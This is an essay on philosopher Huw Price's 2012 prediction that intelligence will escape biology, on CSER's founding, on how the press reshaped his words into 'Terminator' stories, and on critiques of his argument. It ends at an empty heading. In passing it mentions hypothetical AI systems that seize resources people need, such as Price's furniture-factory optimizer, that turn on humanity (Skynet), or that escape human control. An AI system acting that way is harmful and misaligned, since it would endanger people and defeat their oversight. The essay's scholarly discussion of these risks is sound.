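# Huw Price's 2012 prediction that intelligence will escape the constraints of biology

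## What Price said in November 2012, and in which words

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price said that intelligence would probably escape the constraints of biology, in this century or the next. He was talking about artificial intelligence, and about a time when brains would no longer be the only things on the planet with general intelligence. He made the prediction when the University of Cambridge announced that he, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn wanted to set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Newspapers and websites in many countries picked up the remark within two days, and writers have quoted it since, often in different words. Two versions appeared on the same Sunday, and one sounds surer than the other. The short form that people now tend to repeat mixes the two.

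Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. He had come from the University of Sydney, where he directed the Centre for Time. His books, as listed in CSER's *Huw Price*, deal with truth, causation and the direction of time, not computers. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society and the author of *Our Final Century* (2003), on catastrophic risk. Tallinn had co-founded Skype, the internet telephone service.

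Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled sharing a cab in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from cancer or heart disease. In the university's earlier press release, Price had said that Tallinn felt he was more likely to die in an AI accident, but only in his pessimistic moments. Back in Cambridge, Price spoke to Rees, and the two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, says that at the meeting that followed they agreed to establish the centre.

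An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of comparable, permanent damage to humanity's future. Price used the term for such risks arising from human technology. When the journalist Richard Sergay interviewed him for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, in about 2017, Price also counted anything that would end high-tech civilisation and set people back to the dark ages.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. The programs of 2012 were each good at only one kind of job, such as recognising faces or trading shares.

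The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence, so the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. In its release, the university wrongly placed Good's paper in the magazine *New Scientist*, and the error remains in CSER's copy, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Price correctly cited the book series *Advances in Computers* in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his written evidence to Parliament in April 2016.

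### A centre still on paper

The November 2012 announcement was a proposal for CSER, though writers commonly describe it as the centre's launch. Cambridge has encouraged them, since *Existential Risk*, the university's case study for the 2021 national assessment of research, gives the founding date as November 2012. In a release that it still lists under 25 November 2012, the university announced that the three men had "come together to propose a new centre". In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui 2012), the Associated Press reported the same day that the launch would follow in 2013. Headlines may have contributed to the confusion, since the identical text also went out as *Cambridge University to open centre studying the risks of technology to humans*, although its second paragraph still described the centre as "proposed". *New Scientist* correctly reported that the founders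 were running an initiative that "wants to create a centre", in a story that CSER excerpts as *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*.

The project also predated that weekend. Price told Hebden that CSER had existed, at least online, since its website began in June 2012. By 5 August the site had an essay on whether people could keep a powerful AI under control, CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). The project may have been mentioned publicly even before the website began. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, betterthanwell (2012) recalled that another member had pointed the project out there in April. June is the safer date because it comes from Price, one of the founders.

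In November 2012, CSER consisted of three founders, some advisers and a website. In a comment under that LessWrong post, a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that CSER did not yet exist "in a practical sense" because it had no employees and was still collecting seed money. The centre's acting manager confirmed this the following year in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, where he wrote that the announcement had come before either a physical centre or long-term funding, though he still called it a "high-profile launch". In April 2015, Hebden still found no physical centre to visit, only a network of people and a plan to have three postdoctoral researchers in place by the summer. The press learned of CSER in November 2012, and it is fair to say that Price, Rees and Tallinn founded it that year if founding means agreeing to create it and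 saying so in public.

### Two sentences from one Sunday

The first version of Price's remark, here called the release wording, is in the university's press release. The second, the AP wording, is in Sylvia Hui's story for the agency. The two compare as follows.

| | Release wording | AP wording |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Not named in the sentence; the text around it concerns AGI | "In the case of artificial intelligence" |
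| Certainty | "we may well be facing" | "it seems a reasonable prediction" |
| Time | "At some point, this century or next" | "some time in this or the next century" |
| Event | A major shift in human, perhaps cosmic, history, "when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology" | "intelligence will escape from the constraints of biology" |

Hui clearly had the release, because she quoted its phrase about technologies that could "threaten our own existence" and credited it to the university. But the release contains neither the sentence she attributed to Price nor his remarks in her story about AI risk seeming a "flakey" concern. Price must have given the AP something more, in conversation or in writing. He never disowned the quoted sentence. When Sergay read him a shortened version of it years later, Price explained what it meant and spoke of the time "when I wrote that". He may have been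 referring to a written statement, or he may have been speaking loosely about an old quotation.

The two wordings differ in certainty. In the release wording, humanity "may well" face this shift, so Price commits himself only to a serious possibility. In the AP wording, he predicts that the event "will" happen and says the prediction "seems" reasonable, which hedges the judgment of reasonableness but not the event itself. Someone who put the odds at one in three could comfortably agree with the release wording but would have trouble with the AP wording. Price gave no number in either.

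Price qualified both versions. In the release, he went on to warn of a possible "Pandora's box" moment with AGI, then added, "I don't mean that we can predict this with certainty". "This" most naturally refers to the Pandora's box moment, though it could also be read as covering the arrival of AGI. In Hui's story he said that "we don't know how serious the risks are" and that nobody knew the time scale. The two documents therefore differ less than the two sentences do. Someone who read either one to the end would have concluded that Price thought something very large was likely enough to plan for, but said he did not know when it would come or how dangerous it would be.

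"This century or next" and "this or the next century" both describe a window that runs to about 2200, some 188 years after Price spoke. A window that wide is consistent with his remark about not knowing the time scale.

In both sentences, intelligence "escapes". The surrounding text makes clear that Price had machines in mind, but not how clever they would have to be. In the release, he is speaking about Good's ultra-intelligent machine, "or artificial general intelligence (AGI) as we call it today". But Good's machine was to be far cleverer than any person, while AGI by the usual definition need only match one. Price separated the two in his 2016 evidence, where he used AGI for machines that equal human abilities and "artificial superintelligence" for those that greatly exceed them. Hui's story suggests he meant machines cleverer than people, since there he goes straight on to say that when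 the escape happens "we're no longer the smartest things around". His original prediction could therefore come true in a weaker sense, if machines equal people across the full range of abilities, or in a stronger one, if machines surpass them.

Neither sentence predicts human extinction, which Price treated as something that might follow from the escape of intelligence and might be avoided. The release does open with "extinction-level" risks, and it closes with Price joking about whether anyone will be around for the university's thousandth birthday. In the release, the Pandora's box moment "could be disastrous" if people missed it, and the work aimed to move some probability from bad outcomes to good ones. The danger he described to AP came from machines that bear people no ill will but "whose interests don't include us". His reasons for seeing a danger are separate from the prediction,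 since one can accept that machine intelligence is coming by 2200 and still think the danger small.

### How the two became one

Both versions spread through news agencies on Monday 26 November. The AP sentence spread most widely in full. In the *Independent*, Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) printed all of it without crediting AP, as did Inquirer Technology's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) in the Philippines. The release wording spread through United Press International (UPI), whose *Study of risks to humankind proposed* (2012) drew on the British technology site *The Register* and kept Price's "may well be facing".

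The BBC made the first significant cut in *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, online by 26 November. The article began the quotation at "It seems a reasonable prediction" and left out "In the case of artificial intelligence". The omission was hardly noticeable in an article about robots. But once other people quoted the sentence without the article, it could be taken as a forecast about intelligence in general, and a reader might think of human minds copied into computers, or of people with electronic implants, as easily as of AGI.

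A second cut in the same article distorted Price's meaning more. Price had told AP that AI risk "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", that dismissing such concerns was dangerous, and that he and his colleagues were trying to "push it forward in the respectable scientific community". By "it" he meant the concern. The BBC dropped the sentences about the concern and put the last remark directly after the prediction, so Price seems to want to push forward the prediction, or even the escape of intelligence itself.

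The BBC also wrote that Price had "told the AFP news agency" (Agence France-Presse). It cannot be established whether AFP ever interviewed him. Searches in English, French and Spanish turn up no AFP story with the quotation. All three of the BBC's direct quotations from Price match Hui's AP text word for word, apart from the missing opening, and two reporters conducting separate interviews would be unlikely to get identical sentences. Either Price or the university sent the same written statement to both agencies, which would fit his later "when I wrote that", or someone at the BBC confused the agencies. The Inquirer's copy could have caused such a confusion, because it runs AP's words under a photograph credited to AFP and doesn't credit AP, but there is no evidence that anyone at the BBC saw it. In either case, AP published these words and is the source to cite for them.

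TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse*, out by the same Monday, joined the two originals. It ran the AP sentence, again without its opening words, straight into the next paragraph of the release, which begins "Nature didn't anticipate us", so that the two look like one statement. In it Price calls his prediction reasonable and then, three sentences later, adds that he doesn't mean "we can predict this with certainty". He had said both things, but in different places, and the disclaimer had originally followed the more cautious sentence. TechRadar's version is in one respect the fairest of the early ones, since it gave readers the bold claim and the caution together. But in the article's opening line, the scientists warn of a chance that computers will "annihilate us all within the next two centuries", which applies Price's timescale for the arrival of machine intelligence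 to the end of humanity. Other outlets made the same jump from machine intelligence to human extinction by using pictures of the Terminator.

TechRadar's splice also dropped the "from" in AP's "from the constraints of biology", a word the release did not have either. The resulting clause, "intelligence will escape the constraints of biology", is the form that has stuck. It takes its "will" from AP's version, which was bolder than the release, and leaves out the qualifications in both. People may not all have got the wording from TechRadar, because "escape from the constraints" is slightly clumsy and people drop the "from" without noticing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, dropped it and changed "will" to "might" in conversation with Sergay, who had just read him the sentence with "from" in it.

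By January 2013 the AP sentence was being quoted on its own. The Daily Omnivore's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2013) quoted it with "from" but without the opening words, and supplied the missing context by mentioning AI in the sentence before. The entry still called CSER a "proposed research centre", a detail many later accounts got wrong.

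## Price's argument for the prediction, and the objections to it

Price gave his fullest defence of the prediction in his *New York Times* essay of 27 January 2013, where he recalled the cab ride with Tallinn. He said he had no great expertise in AI and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been during the ride. But he thought there were "strong reasons" to believe that people were nearing the moment when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology.

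### The limits evolution worked under

Price used "the constraints of biology" to mean the conditions under which evolution had to produce the human brain. He described intelligence as the solution to an optimisation problem, in which evolution had to get good performance out of very little time, energy and material. The brain had to fit through a mammal's birth canal, survive inside an animal that moves around in dangerous places, and run on about 1,000 calories a day. Mutation and selection also had to be able to produce it from animals that already existed, within some tens of millions of years. Engineers face none of these limits. A computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as its owner will pay for, and if a design turns out badly, its makers can start again. Machines have their own limits, and Price claimed only that these would be different in many respects.

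He summed up his case in three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents.
2. That intelligence is nonetheless more or less what people are, and it accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to provide a way around the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

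Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on this peak for hundreds of generations, its height lets them dominate the land around it, and its shape has become part of their identity. Technology might now reshape the mountain or raise higher ones beside it. Since the mountain has hardly changed in thousands of years, nobody has experience of living on one that changes.

Only the third proposition is a prediction. The first removes a reason for thinking that human intelligence is the highest possible, and the second explains why it would matter if something overtook it. A reader could accept both and still doubt that anything will overtake human intelligence.

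The third proposition is also broader than Price's remark of November 2012, which concerned artificial intelligence. It includes people with artificially extended brains, whom Price listed among the possible outcomes along with "posthuman" descendants. Readers who took the BBC's shortened quotation to cover brain implants were therefore close to what Price wrote two months later. But when he turned to objections, he defended only the claim about machines, which he called the most contested of the three.

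### Good and Moravec

The idea was decades old by 2012. Price credited I. J. Good, whose intelligence explosion depends on feedback from each machine to the next. According to Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis that Price and Tallinn recommended to their readers, Good expected an ultra-intelligent machine by 2000. Price's own three propositions don't need the feedback, because intelligence would have escaped biology even if machines reached the human level and then improved slowly.

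Price's reasoning is closer to that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he didn't mention. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Moravec argued that if evolution had produced something, designing an equally good version could not be impossibly hard. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains and good eyes separately, which suggested to him that intelligence is easier to construct than people often assume. He saw no reason to treat the human level as an upper limit, and he thought machines would develop so fast that human biology "seems to stand still in comparison". By the time of *Mind Children* (1988), he distinguished biological from "postbiological" intelligence.

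Moravec welcomed the prospect of intelligence escaping biology. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that humanity might come to see intelligent machines as a worthy successor. Price made much the same prediction but worried about it, so his worry can't have come from the prediction alone.

### The objections Price answered

Some people object that nobody can say what intelligence is, so a claim about machines having it has no clear meaning. Price replied, as a pragmatist, that we should ask what intelligence does. He said people stand out from other species because they are much better at controlling their environment. We can then ask whether machines might control it even better, without using the word "intelligence". He expected the objection that "control" is vague too, and pointed out that machines already control things in some sense, since they drive cars.

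The control test suits Price's worry about danger better than it suits his prediction, because something can have a great deal of control without intelligence. Blue-green algae, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen without being able to think. A machine might likewise control a great deal while lacking most human abilities, and it would then pass Price's test without being an AGI. Chalmers had already avoided the word "intelligence" while specifying more exactly what has to grow. He required one capacity, such as programming ability, that helps its owner build systems with more of that capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first. His version, however, supports Good's explosion rather than Price's more modest claim.

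Other critics believe in some basic difference between minds and computers. Price was willing to suppose that they are right and that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he asked why such machines couldn't still control the planet more effectively than people do. This answers several well-known objections, including one from the philosopher John Searle, which Chalmers discusses. Searle held that a system could behave just as a person does and still have no mind. Even if he is right, that system would have the same effect on everyone else as one with a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose's objection is different, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build machines that use those processes too.

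Price had a more direct answer, which he also aimed at people who pointed to AI's poor record up to 2012. In its first part, which he called the "blow to the head", he argued that whatever evolution did to produce human intelligence, most of the result sits inside the skull, where scientists can examine it. Anyone who understood how it worked would know, at least in principle, how to reproduce it artificially. Price and Tallinn had made the same point about AI's failures in an article that CSER put online in August 2012 and that also appeared as The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*. They noted that people could once have pointed to a similar record of failure in heavier-than-air flight. A working example shows that a problem has a solution, even when a long run of failures shows that it is hard. AI's results in 2025 and 2026 have also weakened the objection from its record.

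The second part of the argument was the "blow from below". Price asked his opponents what level of intelligence they thought AI could reach, such as that of fish or early mammals. Whatever their answer, he challenged them to name what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. He had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

This is a good challenge to someone who believes in a sharp barrier, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the work keeps getting harder. A person can doubt that anyone will ever bridge the Atlantic without being able to say exactly where construction must stop.

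Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, directly address the blow-to-the-head argument. They agree that the brain is entirely physical, but argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that no one could ever obtain an adequate model of the brain. Simulating one brain exactly would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

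They also doubt that a machine could learn intelligence from examples, because human life is "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over many cases needn't match what happens along any single path. They borrow an example from economics, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, yet almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run. They argue that, similarly, a system trained on past behaviour isn't guaranteed to cope with situations its training data did not represent.

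Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine that learns from a limited past is not guaranteed to handle new situations. But people also learn from a limited past, and they handle new situations without a guarantee or a mathematical model of their own brains. Price's test doesn't require a copy of the brain either, any more than an aircraft has to be a copy of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to think exact brain simulation hopeless, but that is far from showing that no machine of any design could match what people do.

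Attempts at a formal proof have not closed that gap. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating AGI through learning is intractable, meaning the computation would take impossibly long. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in the proof. The claim concerned human behaviour, but the proof allowed the machine's task to be almost any pattern of situations and responses that a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour may be feasible to learn even if some of those patterns are not. The paper also agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

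### Danger without malice

Price expected machines to be dangerous because they would be indifferent to people, as he had already told the AP. In the University of Cambridge release, he compared people to gorillas, which he said are dying out because humans control the environment to suit themselves. Active hostility, he said, has little to do with it. In the 2013 essay, he gave the example of an automated furniture factory, which people worried about such machines would call a "dumb optimizer". The factory's goal is to produce more furniture, and it works out that it could do so by taking over resources that people need to survive. The goal is simple, but the machine would have to be very capable to do this against human resistance. Price added that nobody expects a furniture factory to do philosophy, and asked whether that made it any less dangerous.

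Price and Tallinn explained in The Conversation why they expected machines to be indifferent. They argued that people value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history they share with other animals but not with computer programs. They therefore saw no reason to assume that a machine would care about the same things, or that it would be hostile, since hostility is also an animal emotion. One reader in a LessWrong thread, *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, called the essay one of the only mainstream articles written with an understanding that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious.

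One weakness of the gorilla comparison is that people have at least some say in what they build machines to do, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans came to want. In 1994, Moravec thought people could use that influence to build laws into intelligent robots and make them happy to obey, though he expected the occasional rogue. Price said only that he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through in reasonable shape, which is more modest and easier to defend than a claim that such control would fail.

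### From possible to likely

The brain shows that matter can be intelligent, so it is hard to defend the claim that technology will never produce intelligence. But Price's third proposition is that technology is *likely* to do so, which requires further argument. He conceded that biology might have reached some fundamental maximum, which would rule out machines cleverer than people but not machines that equal them. He also conceded that working out how the brain produces intelligence might be beyond people for the foreseeable future, which would rule out both. To each possibility he replied by asking whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it, which is a reason to take precautions but has no bearing on how probable machine intelligence is.

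Chalmers made a similar argument. He held that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that an emulated brain would be an AI. The blow to the head supports the first premise. The extra step is the second premise, a forecast that Chalmers defended by pointing to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. Price said much less about progress in his essay. Even if a program could simulate the brain efficiently, humans may never be able to write it, a possibility the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

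The fact that a blind process produced human intelligence can't show by itself that intelligence was easy to evolve, or that engineers could produce it fairly easily. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem in detail. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any intelligent inhabitants would find that it had evolved on theirs. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, since it rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

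Price's argument avoids most of this difficulty. However unlikely the brain was to evolve, scientists can now study it, so they don't have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced it. They may not be able to understand it well enough, though, and Price offered no evidence that they can beyond the lack of any obvious obstacle.

Price concluded that he saw "no good reason to believe" that intelligence would never escape from the head, or that it wouldn't do so on a timescale people could reasonably care about. This shifts the burden of proof onto the doubters. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects to a similar move by believers in an intelligence explosion. He writes that it is not enough to support an extraordinary claim by showing that something is physically possible or that the evidence fails to rule it out.

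Thorstad, however, is arguing against explosive growth, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He also cites two surveys of AI researchers, published in 2016, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by about the middle of the century. Price's prediction is less extraordinary than the one Thorstad attacks, but it still needed positive support, and Price gave less than the word "likely" requires.

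Price's practical conclusion, that machine intelligence should be studied, requires only that it be a serious possibility. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is improbable. His essay makes a good case that machine intelligence is a serious possibility, so it supports the release wording better than the AP wording.

### Where the two centuries came from

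In the 2013 essay, Price wrote of a tipping point "at some point over the horizon" and said that people were nearing it, but he gave no dates and didn't mention the window of "this century or next". He and Tallinn had been a little more specific in The Conversation, where they said that some trends pointed to the middle of this century and cited work by the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on when it might become possible to scan and emulate a brain. They also compared human intelligence to a fixed bar and computing to a steeply rising curve, and said that the two seemed destined to cross.

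But a rising curve can flatten, and this one mostly measured computing power, while the bar represented intelligence. Price and Tallinn admitted that they didn't know how large the gap was. Price may have taken his time window from Chalmers, though he never said so. Chalmers allowed "centuries" as a cautious alternative to the decades that enthusiasts were predicting.

Moravec's forecasts show what deriving a date requires and how wrong the result can be. In 1976 he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The standard AI research computer then needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might then begin to think as well as people. In *Mind Children* he allowed forty years, and in 1994 he predicted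 robots with human-level reasoning in the 2030s.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) warned that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times more processing power. The AI pioneer John McCarthy probably wrote it, since the file carries his initials. Chalmers also thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040.

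Even for the most laborious method, simulating evolution, the estimated computing power needed covers too wide a range to be much help. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer they cited managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. If that pace somehow lasted until 2200, computing power would grow by a factor of 10²⁸, just enough to reach the top of the range. But Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, to end this decade, and that most of the rest think it already has. However, Shulman and Bostrom guess that cleverer search methods might reduce the computation needed by a factor of anywhere from 10⁵ to 10²⁵. Price's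 choice of two centuries was reasonable, but he did not base it on a calculation.

### Would the machines be biological?

A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought Price was probably wrong because machine intelligence will itself be biological. The commenter took biology to cover anything that cumulative, adaptive evolution applies to, which includes Siri and Google but not rocks or stars. Another member, Baughn, replied that people don't normally use the word that way and that Price hadn't either.

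Baughn was right about Price, who had listed the constraints he meant. A machine doesn't have to pass through a birth canal or run on a brain's supply of calories, and that would be true even if we called it biological. Chalmers's rule of thumb, that a system is biological if it is made of DNA-based organic material, gives the same answer. The rule is less helpful for the other route in Price's third proposition, altering human minds. Someone whose brain had been enlarged by genetic engineering would still be biological under the rule, but would have escaped some of the constraints Price listed.

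The commenter had a point about selection, which Price counted among the constraints. Intelligence could escape the limits set by skull size, the birth canal and available calories and still be subject to natural selection, because machines that copy and modify themselves would compete with one another, and some designs would spread while others disappeared. Moravec expected this in his "postbiological world", where he thought Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter".

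## How the press turned the announcement into "Terminator" research

Price published his full argument two months after the announcement, so in November 2012 most people who heard of the proposed centre had only the news stories to go on. Many of those stories came with a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot of the Arnold Schwarzenegger films, in which a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. Neither the University of Cambridge release nor Hui's AP story mentions the films.

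### How common the Terminator was

A LessWrong commenter called Manfred went through the 16 news stories that betterthanwell linked to. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text, though these were not always the same stories. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came up less often. Only the *New Scientist* story had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger, but its opening, which CSER reprints, lists "robots that escape our control" first among the dangers.

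This was a quick tally of a small sample. Betterthanwell called the links "a small selection" from two days, when Google News was already listing 119 sources. The selection left out the *Independent*, where Legge's story had a photograph of a violin-playing Toyota robot and mentioned HAL and *I, Robot* but not the Terminator.

Another commenter pointed out that the *Guardian* item mentioned the Terminator only in its heading. Rees had written the text underneath, a short account of existential risk that contained no science fiction and was more about other dangers than about AI. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, an article in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, quotes him as writing that some new hazards could be so catastrophic "that even a tiny probability is disquieting". He gave the recent financial crash as an example of the unlikely but serious events that people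 prefer not to think about.

The science fiction and the emphasis on AI came partly from the university's release, which opens with Good's ultra-intelligent machine, gives AI far more space than any other danger, and mentions that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Hui brought up HAL. But the newspapers added the Terminator themselves, and it suited Price's case badly because it hunts people on purpose, while he was worried about machines that would be indifferent to them.

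### "Terminator studies" and the "four greatest threats"

The phrase "Terminator studies" goes back at least to the British tabloids. Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, posted on 26 November 2012, quotes an unnamed article about a centre for "terminator studies" that would examine "the four greatest threats to the human species". The next day, the Indian newspaper Millennium Post used nearly the same sentences in *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'*, its version of an agency report, and credited the *Daily Mail*. Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, also published on 26 November, credited *The Sun*, though a print version now carries a 2015 date.

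The *Mail* and *Sun* versions are so alike that one paper probably followed the other, or both followed a third, possibly the *Sunday Times*, whose writer Bryan Appleyard had interviewed Price for an article on the subject. The *Sun* story quotes Price warning of "yielding control over the planet to intelligences that are simply indifferent to us", a remark that appears in neither the release nor Hui's story. Its readers therefore did see his actual worry, though the headline was about something else. The passages of Appleyard's article that other writers have quoted do not include "Terminator studies", and it is unclear who coined the phrase.

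The four threats in the tabloids were artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Satherley's New Zealand news story of 25 November, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (2012), lists the same four and credits the *Huffington Post*, so the list was probably circulating before the Monday papers. The centre's own website had a different, unranked list. According to Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012), the site named AI, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The BBC listed the last four but left out AI, although its article was about robots.

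SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) then combined the two. It reported that the dangers on the BBC's list "have been identified" as the "four greatest threats" to humanity. Artificial intelligence was not on that list, even though the article was about a robot uprising. Nobody at Cambridge is on record as identifying either set of four as the greatest.

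### How "the concerns" became a robot uprising

The concerns in Hui's story were that computers might start directing resources towards their own goals, to the detriment of human goals such as environmental sustainability. Price told the AP that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous" because nobody knew how serious the risks were. He objected to such dismissals again in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to an editorial in *Nature*.

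The BBC kept only the word "dangerous" from the quotation, reporting that "the scientists" said it would be dangerous to dismiss concerns "of a potential robot uprising". The uprising was the BBC's own phrase, and it changes the danger, because machines that revolt must want to be rid of their masters. The article did quote Price as saying that the machines would not be malicious, but only near the end, after the headline, a picture of the Terminator and a summary of what Skynet did.

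Other sites repeated the BBC's version the same day. Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012), on the robotics site Robohub, reproduced the sentence with another Terminator picture. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) also cited the BBC and announced research into robots taking over the world "Terminator style".

On 27 November SiliconANGLE attributed the warning to Price personally, reporting that he had told AFP it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a robot uprising. The AFP credit came from the BBC and is doubtful, since the words were AP's. SiliconANGLE also wrote that Price thought the threat "quite a reasonable one", but he had been describing a prediction about intelligence. It put the BBC's paraphrase about robots and computers becoming smarter than humans inside quotation marks, as if Price had said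 it. It also introduced his remark that the machines would not be malicious by saying that people needed to worry about more than "just a malicious threat", which made malice one of two dangers.

Some writers also distorted the AP story without going through the BBC. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet* quoted the prediction in full and correctly credited the AP. But it replaced Hui's "When that happens" with "Should that Terminator-style future come to pass, he added", which makes Price appear to bring up the Terminator himself. Grist, an American environmental magazine, told readers that robots "might try to wipe us out" and then quoted Price saying that they would not be malicious. At least one headline based on the same AP story, io9's *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*, got this point right.

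### How Tallinn's bad moods became a statistic

According to the University of Cambridge release, Tallinn thought only "in his pessimistic moments" that an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. *The Register* fairly shortened this to say that Tallinn "sometimes feels" this way. But its headline ended with "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", in quotation marks, although nobody in the release had said so.

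The gaming magazine *The Escapist* took its story from *The Register*. The Wooster's headline was "What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots? Probably Robots", though its article said that Tallinn only "sometimes" felt robots were the likelier cause of his death. The headline was plainly a joke, but it turned his occasional gloom about his own death into a forecast about the reader's. The Mancunion used "Terminator Studies" as its headline but kept the reference to Tallinn's pessimistic moments.

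One commenter on the *Escapist* story, writing as a programmer, thought it impossible to create a humanity-destroying AI by accident. Another complained that the Cambridge group was assuming machines would be hostile, "which there is no reason to assume". Price would have agreed on that point, and the article had quoted his gorilla comparison, in which people do the damage without hostility. These comments are too few to show how the public understood the story, but they suggest that an accurate quotation in an article did not always undo the impression its headline made.

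### How a date for intelligence became a date for annihilation

TechRadar warned of annihilation within two centuries, applying Price's window for machine intelligence to the end of humanity. Price did think machine intelligence might lead to extinction, but he had said nothing about whether that would happen before the window closed. If machines reached human-level intelligence in 2190, any disaster they caused might well come after 2200. TechRadar did keep the word "chance", but it also reported that the founders thought computers were "set to become Earth's dominant species", when Price had only asked people to imagine competing with such a species.

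Other reports shortened Price's timeframe. Complex wrote of machines that people would invent "within the next 100 years or so". Satherley quoted Price's two centuries correctly, but then said that humans could go the way of other species "in the next century" if computers somehow became self-aware. Price had not mentioned self-awareness to the AP. Fox News added Rees's warning that humanity could wipe itself out by 2100. The warning came from Rees's 2003 book and concerned human destructiveness in general, but in a story about "Terminator studies", readers could easily take 2100 as the date by which robots might wipe out humanity.

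### The dispute over the *Sunday Times*

Appleyard's article led to a complaint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risks of advanced AI. Appleyard had written that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed "simplistic" about moral norms. By Appleyard's account, Yudkowsky had said "You would not kill a baby", implying that this norm would be easy to program into a machine. Appleyard replied that some people do kill babies, citing the SS.

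MIRI's *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite* objected that the institute had spent a decade arguing that such a norm is extremely hard to program. The institute thought human values were too complex to list as rules, so an AI would probably have to learn them from people. Even that would not be enough, because moral views change, and a machine with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

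Appleyard had also contrasted MIRI with the Cambridge group, which he thought "much more sophisticated". His evidence was Price's remark that human minds probably occupy "some tiny corner" of the space of possible intelligence. MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky had already said this, with the same image of a corner, in a paper he wrote in 2005. MIRI told Appleyard of the mistake, but he denied making one.

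MIRI has the stronger case. In its published work, it argues the opposite of what Appleyard took Yudkowsky to believe, and the word "implying" shows that Appleyard was drawing an inference. But nobody else can check what Yudkowsky said in conversation, and betterthanwell went too far in suggesting that Appleyard was dishonest. The error flattered Price, since it credited him with insight at the expense of people who had been making the same argument for years.

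### Why the robot took over the story

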